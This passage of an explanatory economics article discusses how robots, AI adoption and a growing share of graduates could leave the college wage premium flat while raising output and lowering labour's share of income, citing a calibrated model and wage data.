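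Chalkbeat's *For generations, more schooling meant better jobs* concludes that most data do not support the claim that AI has already ruined young graduates' prospects. It also describes an experiment in which highly educated people did much better than others on a workplace task, but lost most of their advantage when everyone could use AI. If the same happens in ordinary jobs, the premium could fall further. So far, the wage data are consistent with a small negative effect of AI but do not establish a large one.

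### How opposing forces can keep the premium flat

A flat premium does not by itself refute the models, because AI and education can offset the effect of robots. In the calibration of Bloom and colleagues, doubling the stock of robots raises the premium from 2.00 to 2.58. The premium returns to 2.00 if firms also acquire AI worth 78 percent as much as the robots, or if the graduate share of the workforce rises from 37 to about 50 percent.

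The premium would then be roughly unchanged. With traditional capital fixed, wages in both groups would also be within about 1 percent of their original levels. But output would be 67 percent higher in the case with AI and 43 percent higher in the case with more graduates, and most of the gain would go to the owners of machines. The calibration exaggerates the importance of robots, so these figures only illustrate how the effects can cancel.

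The same flexibility makes the models hard to test, because economists who can choose the elasticities and the stocks of machines freely can fit almost any path of the premium. Data on education limit these choices. According to McKay, the supply of graduates grew about as fast in the 2010s, when the premium was flat, as in the 1980s, when it was rising. Faster growth in education therefore cannot explain the plateau, and demand for graduates must have grown more slowly. He suggests that firms found it easier to replace graduates with other workers.

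Labour's share of income falls by 40 percent in the example with AI and by 25 percent in the one with more graduates, even though the premium ends where it started. It would therefore be much harder to explain a flat premium by large but offsetting stocks of robots and AI if the labour share were also stable. Up to 2019, the American labour share was roughly stable as a share of income net of depreciation, but fell by several percentage points as a share of gross income.
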